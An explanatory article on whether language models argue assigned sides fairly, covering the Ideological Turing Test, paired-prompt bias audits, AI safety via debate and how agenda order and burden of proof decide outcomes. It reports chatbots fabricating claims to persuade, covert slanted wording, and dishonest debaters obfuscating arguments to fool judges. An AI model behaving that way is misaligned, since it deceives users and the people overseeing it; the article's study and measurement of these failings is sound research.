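# Whether language models argue assigned positions fairly, and how AI-run debate rules affect outcomes

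## What it means to argue an assigned side fairly

Users can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to argue a particular side. A user might ask for the strongest possible case for rent control and then ask the same model for the strongest possible case against it. Current models will usually write both. People also use models to decide which of two arguments is better and to set the rules under which others argue. A system that did all of this fairly could in principle serve as a neutral arbiter, so it matters how well models do each part.

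The rent-control exchange has three roles. The model is the debater, and its assigned position is the side it must defend, whatever it would say if the user asked for its own view. The judge reads the two essays and decides which side won, and may be the user, an audience or a second model. The user is the rule-setter, and chose the motion, meaning the statement up for debate, by typing "rent control" and not, say, "a 3% cap on yearly increases for sitting tenants". A user who also fixes the length, the speaking order or the criteria for winning has written a debate protocol, the full set of rules under which a debate runs and ends in a decision. One model can fill all three roles, and fairness in one is no evidence of fairness in the others. For example, a model might write two excellent essays and then, as judge, favour whichever it read last.

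A language model can argue either side of a dispute because its training text includes writing from both sides. It learns by predicting the next words in text that includes tenants' leaflets and landlords' briefs. A request to argue one side makes the words typical of that side more probable, which requires no conviction. According to *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), a study of how moral instructions shift a model's political answers, such outputs simulate a position from patterns in the training data and the prompt, and readers should not treat them as beliefs.

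Older debating systems needed far more task-specific engineering. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, described IBM's Project Debater, which searched some 400 million newspaper articles and used separate modules to find arguments, rebut the opponent and arrange the speeches. In February 2019 it debated the champion debater Harish Natarajan on preschool subsidies and lost, Nature Asia reported. Its builders thought it implausible that a single neural model could do the whole job. A single general-purpose model now does it from written instructions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran three-round debates between existing models with no extra training.

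A model that can argue both sides may still argue one better than the other. After the first stage of training, developers reward some kinds of answer over others, and most products have a system prompt, a standing set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes both for the company's own model: training that rewards answers close to a list of written character traits, and a system prompt that can make a substantial difference to the responses. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, chatbots have historically leaned liberal, sometimes by design, and political pressure could push them the other way. Training also limits how extreme a position a model will take. *POW* (2025) looked for the most extreme positions each of 28 models would espouse, using the Political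 Compass Test, a questionnaire that scores answers on left–right and authoritarian–libertarian axes. A model may argue a position beyond its range badly, or refuse to argue it.

The user's wording also matters. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that changing only the contested terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models. The experiment measured which side the models took, not how well they argued an assigned one, but it suggests that the wording of a motion has some influence on the response. *Political Plasticity* (2026) found that models also differ starkly in how far they adapt to a user's preferences, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

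### Four tests of a fair case

Suppose the user now has both rent-control essays. Four things are worth checking, and an essay can pass any one of these checks while failing another.

One test of whether someone has argued fairly for rent control is whether people who favour it would accept the case as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan named this the Ideological Turing Test in a 2011 post on Econlib, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. In Caplan's version, a person tries to pass for an ideological opponent. He was answering Paul Krugman's remark that liberals can state the conservative view but conservatives cannot state the liberal one. Caplan proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test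 among libertarians. Anthropic has adopted the test as an aim for Claude, which should describe each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support".

People pass the written version more often than Krugman's remark would suggest. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. About half were faking their affiliation, and 746 others tried to spot the fakes. The readers did no better than chance, even when the statements claimed to come from their own party. But the readers couldn't question the writers, and an hour of questioning was the hard part of Caplan's design.

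Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into a score in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They had 600 people in Britain write reasons for and against their own position on veganism, Brexit or Covid vaccines. Other people then rated how far they agreed with each reason, without knowing who had written it. An imitation passed if people on the imitated side agreed with it about as much as they agreed, on average, with their own side's reasons. Pass rates ran from 54% on vaccines to 71% on veganism. However, this threshold is lower for groups that agree less with their own side's reasons. Non-vegans rated theirs 4.49 on a seven-point scale, so vegans imitating them passed 71% of the time by this measure but only 32% of the time when a pass required "agree" or "strongly agree".

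Recognition can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the argument. When the law professor Ilya Somin, a libertarian, tried to write as a liberal, more readers judged the attempt a failure than a success. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), Somin attributed this partly to readers knowing who was writing and partly to his leaving out much of the other side's aggressive rhetoric. Language models tend to err in the opposite direction. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models posing as partisans on social media wrote replies that looked ideologically coherent but caricatured each camp by overusing its typical markers. More than 49% of the replies from one model, Mistral, contained emojis and hashtags.

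The second thing to check is whether the model helps both sides equally well, a check that two caricatures could pass. Anthropic calls this even-handedness, meaning equal depth, engagement and quality of help for opposing sides. Its example of a failure is a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and offers bullet points for the other. The pair would be unfair even if every bullet point were true and supporters recognised each one. The help has to be equal, but the resulting essays don't have to be equally convincing. If the evidence on a motion is lopsided, a model can make them equally convincing only by inventing something for the weaker side.

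Neither recognition nor parity guarantees that an argument is true. Brand and colleagues told their raters that nobody had fact-checked the reasons and asked only whether they agreed. One reason in the vaccine set, edited into the first person, was "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." It would have passed if enough vaccine opponents had agreed with it. A model is also more likely to invent claims when the user asks for the strongest case. Across three British studies, nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with chatbots, and the bots were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. The researcher David Rand told Scientific American that once accurate evidence runs out, such a bot starts "grasping at straws and making up claims".

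The last check is whether the case stands up to an opponent. An essay for rent control may truthfully report that tenants in controlled flats pay less, but never mention the people still looking for a flat. It is persuasive when read alone, but may stop being so once an opponent asks about those people. A false claim can also survive a debate because the opponent has no way to check it. Carro and colleagues found a similar mismatch between quality ratings and persuasiveness in debate on moral and opinion questions. They established each model's prior belief, meaning the answer it gave consistently when asked directly. The models were more persuasive in debate when they argued for that belief, even though a second model rated the arguments against it higher for quality when comparing the two sides directly.

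This list deliberately leaves out one-sidedness. A user who asks for the strongest case for rent control expects a one-sided text and can ask for the opposite case in the next message. Such a text is fair if its facts are right and the model would give the other side the same treatment. Hedging, which means adding caveats or opposing arguments to a case that the user asked for, can do more harm. Suppose a model writes an essay for rent control without caveats, but opens its essay against rent control with a paragraph on families who might lose their homes and closes it with a reminder that many people disagree. A reader who saw only the second essay would consider it balanced, even though the model gave that side a weaker case than it gave the other.

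Anthropic measures even-handedness separately from how often a response contains qualifications such as "however" and "although". A model that hedges both essays equally could score well on even-handedness and still not have written what the user wanted. Anthropic also wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, which for a debater with an assigned position means defending only one side. That aim is in tension with one of the character traits the company has used in training, which commits the model to explaining different perspectives with nuance "rather than defend solely liberal or conservative positions".

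### The debate game and its central assumption

The best-known proposal for debate between AI systems also relies on testing a case against an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI debaters and a human judge. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

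"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them makes a statement that the judge can assess and that the other no longer expects to overturn. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents found most worth contesting, not a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali.

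The purpose of debate was to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers train models partly on human judgments of their answers, and that stops working once the humans cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues made the hoped-for gain precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm limited to quick checks, meaning that its running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the question. This judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one agent's answer. With two perfect debaters and polynomially many turns, it can settle everything in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger.

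For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many there are below half of it. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the two halves must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again and Bob picks again, until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

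All of this rests on the paper's central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it. The supporting experiment was small. A classifier that saw only six random pixels of a handwritten digit named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, whereas debaters using words can misstate the evidence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published six months later, listed as open questions whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether humans can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

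In the basic game, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues counted this as a safety feature, because nobody is rewarded for defending a falsehood on instruction. In their experiment, however, they assigned one debater to be honest and one to lie, to see whether honesty would win, and much of the later work also assigns sides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped the rule that a judge must vote against any debater caught in a lie, which it traced to the 2018 paper, because its human debaters sometimes just misread the text they were arguing about. It also established the usual comparison condition, consultancy, in which one model or person argues for one answer without an opponent. The judge can question the consultant, but no one has a reason to expose a bad answer. If debate helps, judges should do better with it than with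 consultancy.

That comparison needs a right answer to score against, and contested questions of value do not have one. Carro and colleagues point out that earlier experiments counted any defence of an incorrect answer as lying, although a speaker lies only if they believe the claim is false. A debater that sincerely holds the wrong view might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one, in which case the supposed disadvantage of lying would disappear. The problem is greater on subjective questions, where neither the judge nor the debaters have a correct answer to refer to. Irving and colleagues had already acknowledged that a person could trust debate to tell a cat from a dog and still doubt it on complex moral questions, and they left testing biased judges on such questions to future experiments.

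Rent control involves disputes about both facts and values. Whether a particular cap reduced building in a particular city is a factual question, and an opponent with the figures can expose a false answer. How much to weigh the security of present tenants against the prospects of future ones is a question of values, and a debater can defend either weighting without making a false claim for the opponent to refute. The judge must still name a winner, so the zero-sum reward favors whatever persuades that particular judge. One response is to stop naming a winner and look for the answer that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible, a standard of neutrality called maximum equal approval. When a debate must end in a verdict that facts can't settle, the order of speeches and the burden of proof can have more influence on who wins.

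## Theory: how the rules of a debate can decide its outcome

A rule-setter makes six choices before the debate starts: how to word the motion, which answers the judge may give, who has to prove what, who speaks last, what the judge should reward, and whether the judge decides the question as a whole or in parts. Any of these choices can favour one side even when both debaters are equally good. Most of the theory comes from the study of committees, courts and referendums, but it also applies to AI debates because its results depend on the rules and the votes, not on who casts the votes.

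### Wording and the list of answers

In 2012 the Scottish Government proposed to ask voters, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The polling firm Ipsos tested the question for *Referendum on Scottish Independence*, interviewing 203 people and holding focus groups with 62 more. Participants understood the question and could answer as they intended. But both supporters and opponents of independence thought that "Do you agree" nudged people towards Yes, though probably only the very undecided. Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" The test measured whether people saw a bias; whether the wording changes votes is harder to establish.

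A motion can favor one side even if it contains no leading phrase. The British government's 2015 draft question for the Brexit referendum was "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. The Electoral Commission (2015) found that people objected because the question mentioned only one of the two options and because "yes" was the answer for keeping the status quo. The Commission's revision put both options in the question and replaced yes and no with "remain" and "leave".

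That repair conflicts with another standard of neutrality. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, says governments should let voters answer only yes, no or blank. It also warns against mentioning the presumed consequences of a vote. "Should the council cap rents so that families can stay in their homes?" breaks that rule, because the two sides dispute whether a cap keeps families in their homes. Whoever sets the rules of an AI debate can easily run it again with the motion reversed to see whether the same side wins, a check that isn't available in a referendum.

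The options offered in a vote can matter more than how the question is worded. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote on public spending in which one body makes a single proposal and the voters either accept it or get a fall-back, such as last year's budget or nothing. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend £10 million on schools and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. The proposing body may never offer that amount. If the fall-back is zero, this voter will accept any proposal up to just under £20 million. If the fall-back is £8 million, the limit drops to just under £12 million.

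A judge who favors a mild rent cap but must choose between "strict rent cap" and "no rent control" will pick whichever is less bad and be recorded as supporting it. The fix is to let both sides add options before the debate and to include "neither" as a choice. Experiments with AI judges have measured how far changes to the list of options can shift a verdict.

### Logical traps in a motion

Some motions contain a claim that one side would dispute if the rules allowed it. The table shows four ways a motion can do this, with invented examples about rent control.

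| Trap | Form | Example | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded question | Every permitted answer grants a disputed claim | "Should the council stop wasting money on rent inspections?" | Deny that the money is wasted |
| False dilemma | A or B; not A; so B, although C is available | "Cap rents or let families end up on the street" | Offer C, such as a housing allowance |
| Begging the question | P, because P in other words | "Rent caps are unjust, since nobody may rightly limit what an owner charges" | Ask for a reason that someone who doubts P could accept |
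| Definition that settles the issue | Define a term so that the conclusion follows from it | "Rent control, meaning a price limit that reduces the supply of homes, should end" | Define it as "a legal limit on rents" and argue about supply separately |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates the loaded question with "Are you still a member of the Ku Klux Klan?" Answering either yes or no admits past membership. Some philosophers deny that this is a fallacy, because asking a question is not making an argument. That objection is weak in a debate, where the rules require both sides to answer and the judge to pick one of the answers.

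A motion with only two options isn't necessarily a false dilemma. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Will you contribute $20 or won't you?" is fair because the two answers cover every case, unlike a choice between contributing and siding with environmental destruction. "For or against this rent cap" is fair for the same reason.

Begging the question is harder for a judge to catch because the conclusion does follow from the premise, so a judge who checks only whether each step follows will accept the argument. The definitional trap often works the same way, with a single word assuming the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murder. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether an execution is murder.

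If the rules let debaters challenge the motion, a debater can identify the disputed claim and propose a new wording before the speeches begin. The opponent replies, and someone other than the author of the motion decides. A debater with a weak case could abuse this by challenging every motion, so a sensible rule allows each side one challenge and requires a written alternative.

If the rules forbid challenging the motion, the debater defending the inspections has no good option. Arguing that the waste is worthwhile concedes the main point. Arguing that there is no waste uses up speaking time, and the judge may mark it as off topic. Refusing to argue forfeits the debate. A model whose system prompt tells it to accept the motion as written can only argue that the waste is worthwhile, and a reader may then blame the debater for a weak case that the rule-setter caused.

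### Burden of proof, last word and criteria

A judge who remains undecided needs a rule about who wins. The usual rule gives one side the burden of proof and treats the other side's position as the default. Changing the default can change the outcome even when nobody's preferences change. Plott (1986) gives an example from American aviation in *Dimensions of Parallelism*. From 1968 the government limited hourly take-offs and landings at four busy airports, and a committee of airlines at each one divided the slots by unanimous agreement. Nobody knew for certain what would happen if a committee failed to agree.

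In laboratory experiments by Plott and two colleagues, committees whose members had identical preferences divided the slots differently under different default rules. Requiring unanimity created strong pressure towards equal shares, and a participant with a large share had difficulty keeping it unless the default protected it. Likewise, a debater whose position is the default can win by creating doubt, which the opponent has to remove.

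People therefore compete over who has the burden of proof. Plott describes a dispute in which railway companies wanted barge operators to publish their rates, arguing that this would increase competition. Sceptics built a small laboratory market to test the railways' general theory. If the theory failed there, the railways would have to explain why it should hold on the Mississippi. Plott acknowledges that the purpose was partly tactical. A fairer rule gives each side the burden of proving its own factual claims and specifies in advance what happens if the judge finds both sides equally convincing.

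Speaking order has a similar effect. In a sequential debate, the second speaker answers the first speaker's speech in each round, but nobody can answer the second speaker in the last round, so a false figure in that speech goes unchallenged. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's speech for that round. This removes most of the advantage, although a new claim in the final round still gets no reply. Rule-setters can ban new claims in the final round. They can also use a side swap, which means running the debate again with the order or the positions exchanged. Researchers have measured order effects in model debates, and a side swap cancels them on average over many debates, but in a single dispute it may just produce one win for each side.

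The judging criteria, and the way scores are combined, can decide who wins a debate. Suppose a judge scores two debaters out of ten for evidence, rebuttal and clarity. The first gets 7, 7 and 4, and the second gets 6, 6 and 8. The first debater wins on two of the three criteria, but the second wins on the total, 20 to 18, and neither method is obviously wrong. Criteria can also favour one side of the question. In a debate on rent control, a judge told to reward the policy that prevents the most evictions is likely to favour it, while a judge told to reward the policy that builds the most homes is likely to oppose it. Publishing the criteria and weights before the debate at least lets the disadvantaged side object.

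### The order in which options meet

When a dispute has three or more options, whoever sets the rules also chooses which to compare first. Suppose three council members are voting on a strict rent cap (A), a limit on yearly increases (B) and no control (C). The first member ranks them A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, A. The third wants no control but prefers a simple cap to a complicated limit, and so ranks them C, A, B. The council votes on two options, then votes between the winner and the remaining option.

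| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 2–1 | C beats A, 2–1 | C |
| B beats C, 2–1 | A beats B, 2–1 | A |
| A loses to C, 2–1 | B beats C, 2–1 | B |

Most members prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Because these majority preferences form a cycle, each option loses to one of the others, and the rule-setter can produce any of the three results by holding back the preferred option until last. This is possible even though everyone votes honestly and a majority supports every decision.

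Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried something like this on their flying club, which was to choose a new fleet of aircraft at a single meeting, by majority vote. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those that remained. Plott later wrote that only one member knew the agenda was meant to bring about that member's favourite fleet, which the club did choose.

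The club might have chosen it anyway, so the researchers recreated the decision in a laboratory. They based the participants' preferences on a questionnaire that club members had filled in after the vote, adjusted to make the outcome somewhat harder to control through the agenda. Participants chose among fewer options, labelled only with letters. Each was paid an amount that depended on the group's choice, and nobody knew what the others stood to earn. The agenda had the same mathematical structure as the club's. When the researchers changed the agenda and kept the payments fixed, the groups' decisions changed.

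The experiment shows that an agenda can decide an outcome, but not that one did so at the club. Plott acknowledged that this conclusion would require the members to have had preferences like those in the laboratory and to have voted in the same way as the participants. Discussion does not seem to remove the effect. Cohen, Levine and Plott encouraged participants to talk to each other in a follow-up experiment. Several theories predicted that this would weaken the agenda's influence, but the agenda remained a predominant factor. Groups also do not reliably punish a chair who exploits the agenda. In an experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, chairs arranged proposals in their own favour and other members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs were more likely than others to return support.

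### How far agenda control reaches

The three-way example depends on the cycle. An option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, called a Condorcet winner, will win a series of paired votes in any order. Most elections have one. *BallotRank* (2026) found one in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. In a collection of 22,309 online polls, however, only 73.6% had one.

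In *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) used 135 sets of real rankings to test agenda control, which means changing the order of votes to change the winner. They calculated what share of the losing options could have won under a different order if everyone voted honestly. When options were voted on in pairs, as in the US Congress and the British Parliament, the average share was zero for contests with three or four options and 3.5% for larger ones.

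Many other European parliaments vote on one option at a time and stop as soon as one gets a majority over everything still to come. Under this rule, a rule-setter can change the outcome by reordering the options, even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose three members rank the options A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner. But if A comes up first, it fails because only one member prefers it to both of the others, and B then beats C. In the same real rankings, the average share of losing options that could have won was 15.7% in contests with three or four options and 8.1% in larger ones. An AI moderator that asks "Can we agree on this one?" about each option in turn is using a similar method, and it would do better to compare options in pairs.

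Long lists of options are also a risk because, in the probability model of *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), the chance of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches certainty as their number grows. A language model can draft fifty compromise proposals in a minute, while a committee usually considers a handful. A cycle among unpopular options does no harm, however, if one option still beats all the others.

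Voters can also look ahead. In the council with the cycle, the vote between A and B comes first, and C wins if everyone votes honestly. But the first member, who likes C least, can work out that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat C. This member therefore votes for B at the start, and B wins. A rule-setter who wants C can look ahead too, and put B against C first, with the winner facing A. C then wins, because the members can see that B would lose to A and that C would beat A. In this example, foresight changes which order the rule-setter needs, but each option still has an order that makes it win.

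With more options, voters who think ahead do restrict a rule-setter who must announce the whole order in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) showed that much of this protection disappears if the rule-setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. In its example, the rule-setter ranks four options W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. One voter ranks them Z, W, X, Y, another X, Y, Z, W, and the third Y, Z, W, X. Voting lasts three rounds, with Z as the first default, and the winner of each round becomes the default for the next.

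The rule-setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass, even though the voters foresee everything. In the last round, two of the three voters prefer W to X, so W passes. In the second round, accepting X leads to W. Rejecting X would leave Y in place, and the rule-setter would then propose X again and win. The same two voters therefore accept X because they prefer to end with W. The first round offers the same choice between ending with W and ending with X. The group ends with W, although all three voters prefer Z, the option they started with.

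Ali and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, the rule-setter always gets their favourite outcome if both they and a majority prefer some alternative to every other option. This condition is common when a decision has three or more separate dimensions, or when the rule-setter can add side payments. The result also depends on a deadline, because unlimited chances to reconsider severely reduce the rule-setter's power. An AI mediator that drafts a new compromise in response to each vote would have this kind of control. Requiring a final vote between the result and the starting point would block W in the example, since everyone would choose Z.

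The flying club's members could not object to an agenda whose purpose they did not know. When the rules are public, the losing side can contest them before the vote. But a majority vote on the order may not settle the matter. If the announced order leads to C, two council members will prefer an order that leads to B, and two will then prefer one that leads to A, so majority preferences cycle among the agendas just as they do among the options. One solution is to draw the order by lot, which leaves the result to chance but prevents any side from controlling it.

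### Splitting the question into parts

Judges can decide a case as a whole or rule on each issue and combine the rulings. The two methods can produce different outcomes. Suppose everyone accepts that a rent cap is justified only if local rents are unaffordable and the cap would not reduce building. Three judges vote as follows.

| Judge | Are rents unaffordable? | Would building hold up? | Is the cap justified? |
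|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The cap wins if the panel votes on each issue and draws the conclusion from those votes, but loses if the panel votes on the cap itself. This discursive dilemma arises even though every judge has reasoned correctly and none has changed position between the two methods. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, took their version from legal scholars, who had noticed it in courts that must find both a valid contract and a breach before holding a defendant liable.

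They also gave a more extreme case. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. If they vote on each premise separately, all three pass by 2 to 1, and the group approves a sacrifice that every member opposes.

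List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every person equal weight, and treats every proposition in the same way. A group must therefore give up one of these requirements, for example by choosing in advance to vote only on the premises or by requiring a larger majority. For the three propositions in the rent-cap case, guaranteeing consistency requires more than two-thirds support. With three judges that means unanimity, so this panel would decide nothing.

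Another way to avoid the problem is to let one person decide. A single AI judge does this, but nobody else gets a vote, and a panel of AI judges brings the problem back. Even a single judge can have a similar problem when its views are matters of degree. If the judge thinks each of two independent premises is 70% likely, both pass a "more likely than not" test, but the chance that both are true is only 49%, so the conclusion fails the same test.

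Protocols for AI debate rely heavily on splitting questions into parts, as in the prime-counting example from Irving and colleagues. This works if the honest debater can always tell which part is false. Their proof guaranteed that by assuming unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither side can find the mistake. The honest debater knows that the argument fails somewhere but cannot show the judge where. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits Barnes (2020) with identifying this flaw, which Barnes called the obfuscated arguments problem.

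*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, claims an answer and breaks it into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then claim that an estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues from there. An estimator who suspects an error somewhere can give lower estimates without locating it. The guarantee holds only for questions with a property called stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates for the parts do not overturn the answer, so a long argument that fails if any step is slightly wrong does not qualify.

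### One dispute under two sets of rules

The following example is hypothetical. A town has closed Mill Lane, which runs past a primary school, to through traffic for a one-year trial that is nearly over. Parents want the lane to stay closed, but shopkeepers want it reopened. They agree to hold a debate, with one AI system setting the rules and another judging. The first system considers two possible sets of rules.

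| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The lane as it is now, closed | The lane as it was before the trial, open |
| Motion | "The council should reopen Mill Lane" | "The council should close Mill Lane permanently" |
| Burden of proof | Shopkeepers | Parents |
| Last word | Parents | Shopkeepers |

Both sets of rules require the side with the burden of proof to make the judge at least 70% sure, and both give the last word to the side defending the default. A reasonable person could support the first set because residents have adjusted to the closure, or the second because a trial should lapse unless someone shows that it worked.

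Suppose that under either set of rules the judge ends up 55% sure that the town is better off with the lane closed. Under the first set, the shopkeepers needed 70% and have 45%, so the lane stays closed. Under the second, the parents needed 70% and have 55%, so the lane reopens, even though the judge thinks the parents are more likely to be right. Running the debate under both defaults would expose this problem, but swapping the speaking order would not, because the burden of proof would stay on the same side. If the standard were lowered to "more likely than not", the lane would stay closed under either set.

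The criteria could tilt the result further. A seemingly neutral instruction to count only documented evidence could help the shopkeepers, who have till receipts, because nobody recorded the near misses outside the school. Under either motion, nobody can propose closing the lane only when children are arriving and leaving, though some parents and some shopkeepers might have preferred that to winning.

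## Audits of paired requests: the case a model writes for each side

Balanced rules don't help much if the debater writes a better case for one side than the other. The user with two rent-control essays could compare them by hand. Auditors do the same with hundreds or thousands of pairs of requests, and usually have a second model grade the answers.

Audits can measure models against their developers' own aims. On its own platforms, Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for a side when asked, to keep its political opinions to itself otherwise, and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Businesses that reach Claude through its programming interface can configure it differently. One of the character traits Anthropic has used in training is in tension with making the best case for a side, because it commits the model to avoiding rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views",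 which a good persuasive essay might do.

OpenAI's Model Spec, updated on 29 October 2026, publicly describes how its models should behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of the detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of the firmer requirements. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the person wants to hear. A user who asks for the strongest case for rent control should therefore get it, while a user who only mentions being a tenant should get an objective answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave this way. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two versions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

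Both companies treat a one-sided argument as something the user has to request. The audits test whether the model responds equally well to requests for either side.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test uses paired prompts, which are matching requests from each side of a dispute. For example, one prompt asks about healthcare from a Democratic perspective and the other from a Republican perspective. The model answers each prompt separately, and a grader model then reads both answers and scores them.

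The test set has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, which works out at one pair for each combination. Some tasks assign a position outright ("argue that…", "write a persuasive essay…"). Others ask for a story, a joke, the research behind a view, an evaluation of the evidence or the model's own opinion. A model's overall score therefore reflects all of these tasks, not only how it argues assigned positions.

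The grader separately scores even-handedness, how often answers include caveats or counterarguments, and how often the model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the main results, which Anthropic published in November 2025. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considered the top four roughly level. The comparison wasn't perfectly equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without one.

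The models differed more in how often they acknowledged opposing views, which Opus 4.1 did in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Refusals were rare, at 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Llama 4.

Later Claude models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In its June 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as similar to earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity, a category broader than politics. Because so many models score in the mid-nineties, the test is now of little use for identifying the fairest.

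The paired-request audit still detects heavily slanted writing. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, ran Anthropic's 1,350 pairs on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers. The released model scored 82.0%. After they trained copies on articles from four editorial viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, the score fell to 49.8%. When they labelled each training article with its slant and asked for unbiased writing at test time, the score was 64.8%. A high score is therefore some evidence against crude slant. However, refusals fell from 8.7% of answers to 0.5% in the copy trained with labels, so a model can become more willing to help and less even-handed at the same time.

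### Equal help in unequal language

A model can write two essays of equal length and depth but favour one side through its wording. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this covert political bias. Most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. They listed 38 techniques in seven categories, such as selecting convenient facts, burying a point in mid-paragraph, or writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it. Each instance may be defensible, so a reader who sees only one answer is unlikely to notice a pattern.

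To find such patterns, they matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, including socialism with capitalism, Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They then asked models to explain how each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, using five wordings, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model. In one pair, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and Christianity. It declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered to criticise particular doctrines and practices instead. It listed ten numbered charges against Christianity, from the concealment of abuse to political authoritarianism, before adding that Christianity is "not one single thing".

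Two measures summarise the answers:

- Sentiment consistency measures how evenly a model treats the two subjects in its rhetoric. A judge model reads both answers together, looks for the 38 techniques, and marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- Helpfulness consistency measures how fully a model does what the user asked. The judge marks each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and counts hedging, moralising and a lack of specific evidence as failings.

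A model could score high on either measure without being fair, so Phan and colleagues report both. A model that answered every request with the same cautious overview of both sides would be consistent in its rhetoric but would not argue for the side it was asked to support. One that argued fully for whichever side was requested would seem very helpful, but it might praise one side in sober terms and the other with slogans.

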